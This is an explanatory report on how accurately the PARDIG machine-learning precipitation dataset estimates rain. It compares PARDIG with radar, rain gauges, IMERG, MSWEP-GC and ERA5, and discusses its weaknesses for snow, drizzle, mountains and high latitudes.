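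Part of PARDIG's lead comes from showing heavy rain more often, since a dataset that rarely shows heavy rain will miss most of it. Over the United States, PARDIG-NRT shows at least 25 mm of rain in an hour about 83% as often as the radar does, compared with less than 20% for IMERG Final and MSWEP-GC.

A user could raise the heavy rates in IMERG or MSWEP until heavy rain appears as often as it does in the radar data, but this would probably not close the gap with PARDIG. When IMERG Final shows rain this heavy, it is correct only 11% of the time, compared with 16% for MSWEP-GC and 24% for PARDIG-NRT. IMERG Final and MSWEP-GC have the lower figures even though they mark only a few cells, which should be the clearest cases. Marking more cells would probably lower both figures further.

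### Results against rain gauges

For rain of at least 1 mm an hour, PARDIG-NRT has a higher CSI than IMERG Final at 89.9% of the 36,678 gauges. IMERG Final is better at 4.6%, and at the other 5.5% the scores differ by less than 0.01, which the researchers count as a tie. The average CSI is 0.36 for PARDIG-NRT and 0.28 for IMERG Final. At more than a third of the gauges, PARDIG-NRT's score is higher by at least 0.10. The gauges where IMERG Final is better are mostly in high mountains, including parts of the Rockies and the Alps.

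Against MSWEP-GC the result is closer. PARDIG-NRT is better at 65.4% of gauges, MSWEP-GC at 19.9%, and 14.7% are ties. MSWEP-GC's average is 0.33.

This comparison favours MSWEP-GC, because its developers corrected it using many of the same gauges that appear in the test. The correction is strongest at the gauges, so MSWEP-GC is probably less accurate between them. PARDIG uses no gauges, so there is no reason to expect it to be more accurate near one. However, MSWEP-GC's correction uses daily totals, which don't show the hour in which rain fell, and this limits its benefit in an hourly test.

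PARDIG's gains are larger in the tropics and subtropics. The columns with percentages give the share of gauges where PARDIG-NRT is better.

| Gauges | PARDIG-NRT CSI | IMERG Final CSI | Better than IMERG Final | MSWEP-GC CSI | Better than MSWEP-GC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30°S to 30°N | 0.36 | 0.24 | 96.8% | 0.27 | 92.5% |
| Rest of the world | 0.36 | 0.28 | 89.3% | 0.34 | 63.2% |

PARDIG-NRT has the same average score in both groups, while the other two datasets do worse in the tropics. This is expected from its training, because the GPM satellite measures tropical rain as readily as rain in Europe or the United States. MSWEP-GC depends partly on ERA5, which does worse with thunderstorms, and on gauges, which are scarce in much of the tropics.

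Most of this difference doesn't show in the global averages, because only 2,841 of the gauges, or about 8%, lie between 30° north and 30° south, which is half of the Earth's surface. If the gauges were spread evenly over the world's land, PARDIG's average lead would probably be larger, though 2,841 gauges are few for such a large area.

All the datasets score lower against gauges than against American or Japanese radar, partly because a gauge covers a smaller area than a grid cell. Faulty gauges lower the scores further. At 25 mm an hour, PARDIG-NRT's average score is only 0.06, compared with 0.02 for MSWEP-GC and 0.00 for IMERG Final.

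### Six-hour and daily totals

Many users need rain totals for periods longer than an hour. Adding up hourly values removes some timing errors. If a dataset shows a storm at 15:00 that really came at 17:00, its hourly values are wrong but its daily total may be right. The competing datasets could therefore match PARDIG's accuracy over longer periods.

Over six hours they do not. PARDIG-NRT and PARDIG-LR both beat every competitor in all three regions, for totals from 1.2 to 42 mm.

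For 24-hour totals, PARDIG-NRT still leads in the United States and Japan. In Europe, MSWEP-GC matches it for totals of at least 2.4 mm and is slightly ahead from 12 to 48 mm. At 24 mm, MSWEP-GC's CSI is 0.26 and PARDIG's is 0.24. PARDIG leads for extreme totals of 96 mm or more. MSWEP-GC also does slightly better than PARDIG-LR in the United States at around 24 to 48 mm a day.

MSWEP-GC's developers correct it with daily gauge readings, which directly improve daily totals, and Europe has many gauges. This is consistent with its stronger daily results. EURADCLIM, the European reference, also includes gauge data and was part of MSWEP's training. For moderate daily rain in Europe, users therefore have little reason to switch from MSWEP-GC to PARDIG for accuracy alone.

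### Testing on the training years

Shalev and colleagues trained PARDIG-NRT on data from 2016 to 2023, and their main radar tests cover the same years. The network learned from GPM satellite data, not radar data, and the satellite passed over only a few per cent of the cells in the radar tests. The overlap in years would be a serious flaw if the network had learned from the radars, because the network could have memorised their measurements.

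The overlap could still improve PARDIG's results, because a network that had memorized a storm from a satellite pass might be more accurate for the same storm outside the satellite's strip. The researchers therefore also tested PARDIG-NRT on data from 2024 and 2025, which they had left out of training.

| CSI at 1 mm/h | Average for 2016–2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US radar | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
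| Japanese radar | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| GPM satellite | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The score did not fall against the American radars. In Japan, 2025 was PARDIG-NRT's worst year of the ten, although the researchers describe its performance as steady. ERA5, HRES and IMERG Early also did worst there in 2025, so the weather was probably harder to estimate that year.

Against GPM, the score fell at every threshold, for instance from about 0.18 to 0.15 at 25 mm an hour. This drop is the sign of memorisation described earlier. The scores for 2024 and 2025 are almost identical, so PARDIG does not seem to get worse further from its training years. Together, the results suggest that the network memorised some of the satellite's measurements, but this did little to raise its radar scores.

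GPM data from 2024 and 2025 also allow a test in places without ground radar. In this test, PARDIG-NRT's CSI at 1 mm an hour was 0.52 in both northern and southern Africa and 0.54 in both South America and South-East Asia, compared with 0.50 in North America. This supports the idea that PARDIG works about as well where there are few instruments. But it is weaker evidence than a test against ground data, because PARDIG learned from GPM and the test can't reveal errors that the two share. Shalev and colleagues give no scores for competing datasets in this test.

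EURADCLIM ended in 2023, so PARDIG was not tested against European radar for later years. The researchers also publish no CSI for PARDIG-LR before 2016, although its maps begin in 1999. The years before March 2014 would be a good test of the method because the network was not trained on them. They are also the years for which people most need PARDIG-LR.

### Ground data that reach PARDIG through ECMWF

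PARDIG uses ground radar and rain gauge data only indirectly. It takes in ECMWF's estimates of the atmosphere, and ECMWF uses American radar and gauge data to make them. Shalev and colleagues write that PARDIG "never uses ground-based radar or rain gauge observations at any stage", which is true only of the data they use directly.

The data come from Stage IV, a set of American rainfall maps that combined measurements from about 150 radars and about 5,500 hourly gauges. *Direct 4D-Var assimilation of NCEP Stage IV radar and gauge precipitation data* (Lopez, 2010) describes how ECMWF developed and tested the use of these maps. ECMWF's system compares the model's six-hour rainfall with the maps, then adjusts the model's temperature, humidity and wind to make its rainfall fit them better.

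The system leaves out much of the data. It uses nothing from west of 105°W, a line near the eastern edge of the Rocky Mountains, from high or rugged ground further east, or from places where snow is likely. It also uses only places where both the model and the observations have rain, because where the model has none, the method can't calculate which changes to the atmosphere would produce it.

ECMWF began using these radar data in its operational forecasts in November 2011, according to one of its presentations (ECMWF, 2012). Those forecasts include HRES, which supplies the atmospheric data for PARDIG-NRT. ERA5, which supplies PARDIG-LR, also uses Stage IV (Hersbach, 2020). ECMWF's documentation for ERA5 lists rain rates from ground radar among its inputs. It lists ordinary land stations as sources of pressure, temperature, humidity and snow depth but not rainfall, so rain gauges outside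 Stage IV do not appear to contribute.

The American test is therefore not completely independent. Its reference, MRMS, uses largely the same radars as Stage IV. PARDIG-LR has the closer connection because it also takes ERA5's rainfall as an input.

The effect on PARDIG-NRT is probably small. In Lopez's experiments, the rain data improved rainfall forecasts over the eastern United States for up to 12 hours, but improved forecasts of temperature, humidity and wind only slightly or not at all. PARDIG-NRT takes those kinds of data from HRES, but not rainfall. HRES and ERA5 benefit from Stage IV more directly than PARDIG does, yet they score only 0.30 and 0.28 over the United States at 1 mm an hour.

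Stage IV contains no Japanese data, so American radar data can't explain PARDIG-NRT's lead over IMERG Final in Japan. At 1 mm an hour, that lead is 0.14, compared with about 0.11 in the United States. Separate scores for areas east and west of 105° west would help measure any effect of the radar data within the United States, although the western mountains would complicate the comparison.

A similar link affects the tests against GPM. ERA5 uses readings from the GPM Microwave Imager, which also contributes to CORRA, the source of PARDIG's training data. ERA5's atmosphere may therefore be slightly more accurate than usual where and when CORRA measures rain. HRES probably uses the same readings, so PARDIG-NRT's scores against GPM could be a little too high even for 2024 and 2025. The researchers excluded IMERG as an input because of the same problem, but it is much weaker here because ECMWF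 combines the imager's readings with many other observations.

### Evaluations by other groups

No outside group appears to have published an evaluation of PARDIG by 5 December 2026, about three weeks after its release. In September, Google DeepMind's paper on WeatherNext 3 reported that PARDIG was substantially more accurate than IMERG Final when compared with radar and rain gauges. But that result was preliminary and for an earlier version, and many of the same researchers also wrote the PARDIG paper.

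PARDIG's developers chose the competitors, regions and scores for their own tests. They used demanding references and reported results that do not favour PARDIG, such as the daily totals in Europe. But they did not include Oya, the existing method most like PARDIG, so the tests can't show how much PARDIG's atmospheric data and global network improve on images alone.

Because the data are open, other groups can fill these gaps. SatRain's data from South Korea and Austria would allow two more tests. Readings that rain gauge owners in Africa don't share internationally would be especially useful, because people there depend most on satellite estimates and MSWEP's developers could not have used them.

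## Does PARDIG capture the shape, movement and timing of rain?

PARDIG's rain areas are closer in size to those on American radar maps than competing datasets' are, and they change at close to the pace of real ones. But PARDIG's maps are still smoother than radar maps, and nobody has established whether PARDIG puts tropical rain at the right time of day. The Critical Success Index (CSI) can't be used to settle these questions because it checks one grid cell at a time.

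### What a score for each cell leaves out

A realistic map can score worse than an unrealistic one. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls in one grid cell and none in the cell next to it. Three estimates of this rain would score as follows:

| Estimate | First cell | Second cell | Sum of squared errors | CSI at 4 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm one cell away | 0 mm | 10 mm | 200 | 0 |
| Smoothed storm | 5 mm | 5 mm | 50 | 0.5 |
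| No rain | 0 mm | 0 mm | 100 | 0 |

The displaced storm has the right size and strength, but its squared error is twice that of a map with no rain. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a misplaced storm is counted twice. The smoothed map scores best on both measures, although neither cell had 5 mm of rain.

Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, works out how much smoothing pays. For a score based on squared error, the best standard deviation for the estimated rain is:

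s = r × sₒ

Here sₒ is the standard deviation of the real rain and r is the correlation between the estimated and real rain. If the correlation is 0.6, a map gets its best score by showing only 60% of the real variation. CSI at high thresholds gives some protection against this, since the smoothed storm in the example would not reach an 8 mm threshold.

Scores for single cells also give little information about the cause of an error. Guilloteau, Foufoula-Georgiou and colleagues (2021), in *How Well Do Multisatellite Products Capture the Space–Time Dynamics of Precipitation?*, point out that such scores treat each cell as independent, although rain in neighbouring cells usually comes from the same storm. A low score could mean that the storm's location, timing or shape is wrong.

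### Five storms

Shalev and colleagues compared PARDIG with radar during five extreme storms, using eight successive maps for each. The table shows the CSI at selected rain rates, averaged over one, three or six hours.

| Storm | Averaging period | Rate of at least | PARDIG-NRT | IMERG Final | MSWEP-GC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas floods, July 2025 | 1 hour | 15 mm/h | 0.29 | 0.08 | Not given |
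| Texas floods, July 2025 | 1 hour | 25 mm/h | 0.10 | 0.02 | Not given |
| Slovenia floods, August 2023 | 3 hours | 7 mm/h | 0.22 | 0.16 | Not given |
| Typhoon Shanshan, August 2024 | 6 hours | 7 mm/h | 0.38 | 0.36 | Not given |
| Storm Ciarán, November 2023 | 3 hours | 1 mm/h | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Storm Ciarán, November 2023 | 3 hours | 4 mm/h | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Hurricane Harvey, August 2017 | 3 hours | 4 mm/h | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
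| Hurricane Harvey, August 2017 | 3 hours | 25 mm/h | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

PARDIG's advantage was largest in the Texas floods, where a cluster of thunderstorms brought extreme rain to small areas of Kerr County. PARDIG showed separate storm cells and followed their rapid onset and movement. But even here, its CSI at 25 mm an hour was only 0.10, so a user could not have relied on it to find the exact places with the most rain.

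A slow-moving front caused Slovenia's most extreme floods in recent decades. PARDIG put the bands of rain over the Julian Alps in about the right place, but it overestimated the rain in the last three of the eight maps, as the storm moved south. A flood model using these maps would have received too much rain late in the storm.

PARDIG's gain over IMERG Final was much smaller for Typhoon Shanshan. PARDIG reproduced the heavy rain north-east of the typhoon's centre and the rain bands hundreds of kilometres away, but its CSI was only 0.02 or 0.03 higher at moderate and heavy rates. Both datasets scored 0 at an average of 25 mm an hour over six hours. That is a total of 150 mm, which is much rarer than 25 mm in a single hour, so the Japanese and Texan scores at this rate are not comparable.

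MSWEP-GC did better than PARDIG in the heaviest rain of both storms for which the researchers published MSWEP-GC scores. During Storm Ciarán, which crossed north-western Europe, PARDIG-NRT scored best for rates up to 1 mm an hour and MSWEP-GC scored best at 4 and 7 mm an hour. During Hurricane Harvey in Texas, PARDIG-NRT and PARDIG-LR tied for best up to 1 mm an hour, and MSWEP-GC scored best at 15 and 25 mm an hour.

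MSWEP-GC may have done well partly because it was trained on American and European radar data and corrected with daily gauge readings. Harvey also struck before GOES-16 entered service, so PARDIG-NRT had poorer satellite images than it has now. PARDIG-LR, which also uses microwave data, scored higher than PARDIG-NRT at every listed rate from 4 mm an hour upward.

The three main examples compare PARDIG only with IMERG Final. The researchers could have included MSWEP-GC for the Slovenian floods and Typhoon Shanshan, which its record covers, and the results for Ciarán and Harvey suggest that it might have been a stronger competitor than IMERG Final. Five chosen storms are too few to establish which dataset is best in extreme weather. Shalev and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their multi-year tests, in which PARDIG performed best in heavy hourly rain.

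### Storms in slightly the wrong place

Neighbourhood scores such as the Fractions Skill Score (FSS) reduce the double penalty by comparing whole squares instead of single cells. Shalev and colleagues calculated the FSS for squares about 25, 50 and 100 km wide.

Larger squares can help show whether displacement is the main problem. In *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (2023), Antonio and Aitchison give a simple formula for a narrow, straight band of rain in the wrong place:

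FSS = 1 − d / w

Here d is the distance between the real and estimated bands, and w is the width of the square. If the estimated band is 10 km from the real one, the score is 0.6 for squares 25 km wide and 0.9 for squares 100 km wide.

At one of the heavy-rain thresholds in the American test, PARDIG-NRT's score rose from 0.55 with 25 km squares to 0.70 with 100 km squares. If the only error were a small displacement of a narrow band, the formula would give about 0.89 for the 100 km squares. Real storms are not straight bands, but the shortfall suggests that PARDIG also misses some storms, shows others that didn't happen or gets their size wrong. IMERG Final and MSWEP-GC have larger errors of this kind. Even with 100 km squares, they scored only 0.37 and 0.51, below PARDIG-NRT's 0.55 with 25 km squares.

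The FSS also depends on how much heavy rain a dataset shows. If a map has heavy rain in exactly the right squares, but over only a fraction k of the correct area in each, its score is:

FSS = 2k / (1 + k²)

When k is 0.2, the score is only 0.38, even if every storm is in the right square. At 25 mm an hour over the United States, IMERG Final and MSWEP-GC show rain less than a fifth as often as the radar does, so their low scores there result partly from showing too little heavy rain.

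Antonio shows that a map often gets a higher FSS if it shows rain too often, and recommends comparing percentiles, such as the wettest 1% of cells in each dataset. This removes differences in how often the datasets show heavy rain and leaves differences in where they show it. Shalev and colleagues used fixed rates in millimetres an hour, so their scores reflect both frequency and location. PARDIG's higher share of correct heavy cells is better evidence than these scores that it also places heavy rain more accurately.

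The usual standard of about 0.5 for a useful FSS is also poorly justified. Antonio and Aitchison found that its derivation combines two different definitions of a forecast, and they recommend comparing the score with that of a random map. Suppose very heavy rain occurs in 1% of 100 km squares and covers a tenth of the 400 cells in each of them. A map with the same number of heavy cells placed at random would score about 0.02. By that standard, even IMERG Final's 0.13 at 25 mm an hour would show some skill. PARDIG-NRT's 0.51 is good because it is far above the random score, not because it is slightly above 0.5.

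### How smooth the maps are

Older satellite datasets lack much of the fine detail of real rain. Guilloteau and colleagues compared five of them, including version V06 of IMERG Early and Final, with radar and gauge data from the south-eastern United States between 2018 and 2020. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a series of maps into waves of different lengths and periods. All five datasets had too little variation at wavelengths below 200 km and periods below four hours. A wavelength of 200 km is roughly a rainy area 100 km across followed by a gap of the same width, so the missing detail includes most individual thunderstorms.

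Shalev and colleagues ran a similar analysis of variation in space alone, using global maps for 2023. At a wavelength of 100 km, PARDIG-NRT had about 1.6 to 3 times as much variation, measured as power, as IMERG, MSWEP-GC and HRES. Random speckles would also increase power, so more power doesn't always mean a better map. MSWEP-GC's maps of Ciarán and Harvey have visible speckles, which may explain why its power stops falling at the shortest wavelengths.

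The researchers therefore also compared the maps with American radar, using a measure called the semivariogram:

γ(h) = ½ × average of [P(x) − P(x + h)]²

Here P(x) is the rain at one point and P(x + h) is the rain a distance h away. Nearby cells usually have similar rain, so γ is small. γ grows with distance and levels off near the overall variance of the map, where rain at one point gives almost no information about rain at the other. Shalev and colleagues define the decorrelation length as the distance at which γ reaches 90% of the variance. A longer decorrelation length means broader, smoother areas of rain.

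| Dataset | Decorrelation length |
|---|---|
| MRMS radar | 150–170 km |
| PARDIG-NRT | 240 km |
| PARDIG-LR | 250 km |
| HRES and IMERG Final | 290–300 km |
| MSWEP-GC | 330 km |

The results come from 200 random hours in 2023. The radar results are given as a range because the researchers reduced the 1 km radar data to the 0.1° grid in two ways, by averaging blocks of 100 pixels and by keeping every tenth pixel in each direction.

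PARDIG-NRT is the closest to radar, but its decorrelation length is 70 to 90 km too long. It is also smoother than radar over the shortest distances, and PARDIG-LR does worse still there because its inputs are coarser. At distances below about 55 km, PARDIG-LR does no better in this test than the best of the other datasets.

Shalev and colleagues argue that PARDIG should avoid much of the blurring that affects AI weather forecasts. A forecasting model that minimises squared error tends to average many possible futures, whereas PARDIG estimates rain from observations around the same time. But some uncertainty remains because satellite images mostly show cloud tops. Some of the remaining smoothness is probably because PARDIG assigns similar probabilities of rain to neighbouring points under the same cloud and converts each point separately.

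The semivariogram measures only whether rain has a realistic texture. A map with realistic storms in the wrong places could pass this test, so the semivariogram can only supplement the CSI. PARDIG does well on both. Its higher CSI is unlikely to come from smoothing, since its maps are less smooth than those of its competitors.

### How quickly the maps change

To test whether a new map every 15 minutes adds information, Shalev and colleagues correlated American rain maps with later maps from the same dataset. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pattern had not changed.

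| Time between maps | MRMS radar | PARDIG-NRT | IMERG Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.67 | 0.79 | No map |
| 30 minutes | Not given | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 60 minutes | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

PARDIG's maps therefore change substantially from one to the next, though more slowly than the radar's. The largest known difference between the two is at 15 minutes. PARDIG receives a satellite image only every half hour, so it has to estimate some of the changes between images. After about two hours, its correlation is almost the same as the radar's.

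IMERG's correlation is higher partly because its maps show half-hour averages, while the PARDIG and radar maps in this test show single moments. A small shower moving at 60 km an hour travels 30 km in half an hour, so averaging turns it into a streak 30 km long. The next map shows another streak that starts where the last one ended, and any overlap between them raises the correlation. Two snapshots half an hour apart would show the shower in two separate places.

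Averaging should matter less when the maps are one or two hours apart, but IMERG still changes more slowly than PARDIG. Shalev and colleagues think morphing, IMERG's method of moving rain patterns between satellite passes, probably causes the rest of the difference. Averaging the PARDIG and radar maps over the same half-hours would show how much each cause contributes.

These correlations combine movement with growth and decay, and don't show whether PARDIG moves a storm in the right direction. The CSI gives some evidence on this. Against the radar's instantaneous rates in 2023, PARDIG-NRT's CSI at 1 mm an hour was between 0.424 and 0.428 at all four quarter-hour steps. If PARDIG repeated the rain pattern from the hour, the score should fall at the other steps.

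### When rain starts and stops

Users who need to know when a storm starts have less evidence. Li, Guilloteau and colleagues (2023), in *How well does the IMERG satellite precipitation product capture the timing of precipitation events?*, tested IMERG Final V06 against American radar data from 2018 to 2020. They defined an event as an unbroken run of half-hours with at least 0.1 mm of rain an hour in one grid cell.

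IMERG detected only about half of the radar's events, and about half of the events in IMERG matched none in the radar data. Nearly 40% of these mismatches were timing errors, in which the other dataset had an event less than three hours earlier or later. When IMERG did detect an event, it got the starting time right only about one time in five, and it put the peak 17 minutes too early on average.

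Shalev and colleagues report no such test for PARDIG. PARDIG's higher hourly CSI suggests it makes fewer large timing errors than IMERG, but an hourly total can be correct even if the estimated rain starts 20 minutes early. Other researchers could use the 15-minute maps to repeat Li and colleagues' test in finer detail.

### Rain at different times of day

Errors of an hour or two also appear in the daily cycle, the average pattern of rain over 24 hours. Shalev and colleagues divided the average rain at each hour by the region's overall average, so the comparison shows errors in timing and relative strength but not in the total.

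Over the Great Plains of the United States, rain peaks between late evening and early morning. Strong winds about a kilometre above the ground bring moist air from the south at night, and clusters of thunderstorms arrive from the west. PARDIG follows the radar closely here, and IMERG Final and MSWEP-GC do about as well. ERA5 misses the evening build-up and shows too much rain during the day.

On Kyushu, in south-western Japan, the radar shows rainfall peaking at about 08:00 local time. PARDIG and IMERG Final match this, while ERA5 and MSWEP-GC show an exaggerated peak at about 15:00. MSWEP-GC uses ERA5 as an input, which may explain its error. Over the European Alps, PARDIG gets the time of the late-afternoon peak right but makes it too strong and shows too little rain at night and in the early morning. It also shows too little rain and snow there in winter relative to summer.

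The datasets differ in three tropical regions without dense radar networks: Central Africa, South Asia and the monsoon region of South America. In all three, ERA5 has the earliest and strongest afternoon peak in rainfall. PARDIG's peak comes about an hour later, and IMERG Final's comes one to two hours after PARDIG's. PARDIG's peak is sharper than IMERG Final's.

ERA5's rainfall peak is probably too early, because models of its kind are known to start thunderstorms too soon over land. But this doesn't show whether PARDIG or IMERG Final is closer to the truth. PARDIG takes its atmospheric data from HRES, a similar model, so it could inherit part of the early bias. IMERG Final's later peak could also be wrong, although Li and colleagues found that it tends to peak early in the United States. Hourly rain gauges in these regions could help show which is more accurate.

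## Where and when is PARDIG least reliable?

PARDIG is least reliable for snow and drizzle, near the poles, and in the years before 2008. It also does worse than IMERG Final at some mountain gauges. The problems with snow, drizzle and high latitudes may all arise because PARDIG was trained on data from a radar that misses much light precipitation. Shalev and colleagues suggest this explanation but haven't tested it. The problem before 2008 probably comes from changes in the satellites, and it matters most to people studying whether rainfall is increasing.

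### Mountains

IMERG Final beats PARDIG-NRT at 4.6% of rain gauges, about 1,700 in all, mainly in high mountains in the middle latitudes. Shalev and colleagues don't publish scores by altitude, so the share of mountain gauges where this happens is unclear. They write that PARDIG has a smaller lead, and occasionally a deficit, at some high sites, which suggests that it still does better at many of them.

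Rain in mountains is difficult to measure by radar from orbit. The ground returns a much stronger echo than rain, so the software discards the lowest part of each measurement. In the Alps, a footprint 5 km across can contain both a valley floor and a ridge 2 km higher, and the echo from the ridge hides the rain in the valley. The software then estimates the rainfall rate near the ground from echoes above the ridge. When wind pushes moist air up a slope, much of the rain can form in the hidden layer, so the estimate is often too low.

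In GPM's first two years, its radar estimated less precipitation over Switzerland than the national weather radars did. The shortfall reached 51% over complex terrain in winter. Those estimates came from GPM's radar alone, while PARDIG learned from CORRA, which adds microwave readings but still depends on the same radar echoes.

This weakness can't fully explain IMERG Final's better scores, because NASA calibrates IMERG with CORRA too. IMERG Final also has a monthly gauge correction, which can raise its rates where CORRA's are too low. If this correction explains the better scores, IMERG Early, which doesn't have it, should score worse than PARDIG at the same mountain gauges. Shalev and colleagues have the data to test this but don't break down IMERG Early's gauge scores by location or terrain.

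Gauges also represent mountain rainfall imperfectly. Wang and colleagues point out that a disproportionate number of mountain gauges are at low elevations, so averages based on them are probably too low. A good score at a valley gauge is also weak evidence of accuracy on the ridge above it.

### Alpine winters

Over the European Alps, PARDIG shows too little precipitation in winter relative to summer. IMERG Final, MSWEP-GC and ERA5 closely match the seasonal pattern in EURADCLIM, the European radar dataset.

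Shalev and colleagues divided each month's rate by the dataset's own average, so their comparison doesn't show how much precipitation is missing. Suppose the true totals are 100 mm in a winter month and 140 mm in a summer month. A dataset that catches all the summer rain but only 60% of the winter snow would record 60 mm and 140 mm. Its summer month would be 40% above its average, while the true summer total is only 17% above the true average. PARDIG's exaggerated summer peak could come entirely from missing snow, or partly from too much summer rain.

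The researchers hypothesize that GPM's radar misses snowfall and that PARDIG learned to miss it too. The other datasets' results fit this. ERA5 calculates snow with a physical model, and IMERG Final and MSWEP-GC have gauge corrections, so all three have information about winter precipitation that doesn't come from GPM's radar. Again, a comparison with IMERG Early would help test this, because it lacks that extra information.

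The true shortfall may be larger than the measured one because EURADCLIM includes gauge data, and gauges catch too little snow in wind. The error matters for water supply because Alpine snow feeds rivers in spring and early summer. A snow model that used PARDIG's rates would probably start the melt season with too little snow. None of the other five regions in this comparison is a snowy mountain range, so it is unknown whether PARDIG has the same problem in the Himalayas or the Andes.

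### What the GPM radar misses

A radar can detect precipitation only if the echo stands out from the radar's own noise. The radar on TRMM, the satellite that preceded GPM, could detect rain only above about 0.5 mm an hour, according to *Assessing the Impact of Light/Shallow Precipitation Retrievals from Satellite-Based Observations*. Engineers designed GPM's radar to detect rain as light as about 0.2 mm an hour. Two of PARDIG's 14 bins cover rates below that limit, from 0.01 to 0.2 mm an hour, so the network had few reliable examples of such rain.

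Snow is harder to detect because ice reflects microwaves less strongly than liquid water does. *Evaluation of the GPM DPR snowfall detection capability* compared GPM's radar with the one on CloudSat, an American satellite that observed clouds from 2006 to 2023. CloudSat's radar was more sensitive to light snow because it used a much shorter wavelength. When both satellites passed over the same place at nearly the same time, GPM's radar detected only about 5–7% of the snowfall events that CloudSat's did, but those events contained 29–34% of the snow. On average, the events that GPM's radar detected had about seven times as much snow as those it missed.

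The reference, CloudSat, underestimates intense snowfall, so GPM's radar may detect more than a third of the total mass. Limited sensitivity is only part of the problem, because the processing software also removes some weak snow echoes along with the noise, and the two satellites' algorithms use different rules to separate snow from rain.

Ohata, Shige and colleagues report in *Investigation of the Optimal Degree of Snow Particle Riming* that GPM's standard radar product underestimates snow intensity even when the radar detects the snow. The product relies mainly on one of the radar's two frequencies and treats snow particles as uniform spheres. Real snowflakes stick together or collect frozen droplets, which changes their echoes. A newer method uses both frequencies and allows for these shapes. Better software could improve the estimates from existing measurements, but it couldn't recover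 snow that left no detectable echo.

*Bridging the GPM+CloudSat and GPM+EarthCARE coincidence datasets for expanded observations* (Turk, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that passive microwave sensors have also long had trouble with frozen precipitation and rates below 2 mm an hour. CORRA's microwave readings are therefore unlikely to make up for what its radar misses. For the same reason, adding microwave sounders to PARDIG-NRT might improve its snow estimates less than its rain estimates.

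A better training target may be more useful. Turk and colleagues match GPM's measurements with those of CloudSat and its successor EarthCARE, a European and Japanese satellite. Aoki, Kubota and Turk (2026) write in *Exploring vertical motions in convective and stratiform precipitation using spaceborne radar observations* that EarthCARE's radar is good at observing clouds and high-altitude ice, while GPM's is more effective for rain and for moderate to heavy ice precipitation. Shalev and colleagues mention richer training targets as a way to improve PARDIG in cold seasons, and these radars are an obvious source.

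These studies show that GPM's radar misses a lot of light snow, but they don't show how much of that error is passed on to PARDIG. Researchers could measure that by comparing PARDIG's maps from 2016 to 2023 with CloudSat's snowfall estimates for the same places and times.

### High latitudes

From about 50° latitude toward each pole, both versions of PARDIG show less precipitation on average than the five datasets Shalev and colleagues compared them with. ERA5 and HRES show the most, and IMERG and MSWEP-GC are in between. The averages cover 2,920 days from 2016 to 2023. Nearly a quarter of the Earth's surface is poleward of 50°, including most of Canada and Russia and much of the Southern Ocean.

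*Spaceborne Cloud and Precipitation Radars* reports that, in CloudSat data, precipitation is much more frequent in the middle and high latitudes and is mostly snow beyond about 60°. These regions therefore get a lot of the kind of precipitation that GPM's radar detects worst. Geostationary satellites also view them at a slant, which makes their images less informative. Shalev and colleagues suggest both as causes of PARDIG's lower reliability there.

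PARDIG-LR's averages are also low at high latitudes. It uses microwave sounders on polar-orbiting satellites, which pass over these regions often and don't view them at a slant as geostationary satellites do. Poor geostationary images are therefore probably not the whole explanation, but this evidence is weak because the sounders also have difficulty with snow.

PARDIG has no training data beyond about 67° latitude, an area covering about 8% of the globe. The network has to apply what it learned closer to the equator, so any tendency to underestimate snow between 50° and 67° would carry over. Closer to the poles, the geostationary satellites provide no coverage, and PARDIG-NRT depends almost entirely on atmospheric data from HRES. The maps still give a precipitation rate at every point, but the values beyond 67° are extrapolations.

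PARDIG's low averages are likely underestimates, because GPM is known to measure snow poorly. The averages alone don't prove this, because the other datasets also differ from each other. ERA5 and HRES show substantially more precipitation than IMERG and MSWEP-GC at most high latitudes, and gauges there are few and catch snow poorly.

Tests against GPM data can't settle this, because GPM misses the same snow. For 2024 and 2025, PARDIG-NRT's CSI at 1 mm an hour was 0.51 in the tropics, 0.46 between 20° and 65° north, and 0.44 between 20° and 65° south. It was 0.46 to 0.49 in the five ocean regions researchers tested, and at least 0.50 in every continental region except Europe. These differences apply only to precipitation that GPM's radar detected.

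### How much of the globe is rainy?

PARDIG shows rain over a much smaller area than the other datasets. The second column below gives the share of the globe with at least 0.1 mm of precipitation in an hour, averaged over 400 random hours from 2016 to 2023. The last three columns show how often each dataset has at least 0.2 mm in an hour, as a percentage of how often the radar does. These percentages are calculated from the shares of hits and false alarms that Shalev and colleagues published.

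| Dataset | Rainy share of the globe | US, relative to radar | Europe, relative to radar | Japan, relative to radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARDIG-NRT | 7.4% | 97% | 88% | 80% |
| PARDIG-LR | 6.5% | 94% | 85% | 78% |
| MSWEP-GC | 9.6% | 112% | 124% | 89% |
| IMERG Final | 10.2% | 107% | 104% | 92% |
| HRES | 16.9% | 144% | 148% | 117% |
| ERA5 | 18.2% | 157% | 154% | 125% |

The global shares alone don't show which dataset is right. PARDIG's share could be too small because GPM's radar misses drizzle, and ERA5's could be too large because models of its kind produce light rain too often. More than four fifths of ERA5's rainy area gets less than 1 mm an hour.

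Larger grid cells can also make rain appear lighter and more widespread, an effect that *Dependence of the precipitation intensity distribution on spatial and temporal resolution* (2026) examines in satellite data. Suppose a shower brings 4 mm of rain in an hour to an area of 25 square kilometres (5 km by 5 km), with no rain around it. In a cell 11 km wide, the same water averages about 0.8 mm, so the whole cell counts as rainy and the rainy area becomes 121 square kilometres. In one of ERA5's cells, 28 km wide, it still averages 0.13 mm, and the rainy area becomes 784 square kilometres.

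Cell size explains only a little of why ERA5 shows rain over so much of the globe. HRES has the same grid spacing as PARDIG and still shows rain over 16.9% of the globe. The formulas that both ECMWF models use for small clouds are a likelier cause.

The radar comparison is more informative. ERA5 and HRES show light rain too often in all three regions, while PARDIG shows it slightly too rarely in the United States and clearly too rarely in Japan. IMERG Final is closer to the radar than PARDIG in Europe and Japan. This suggests that PARDIG misses some light rain, but its frequency of light rain is closer to the truth than ERA5's. The three regions contain little open ocean and no polar land, so the result may not hold globally.

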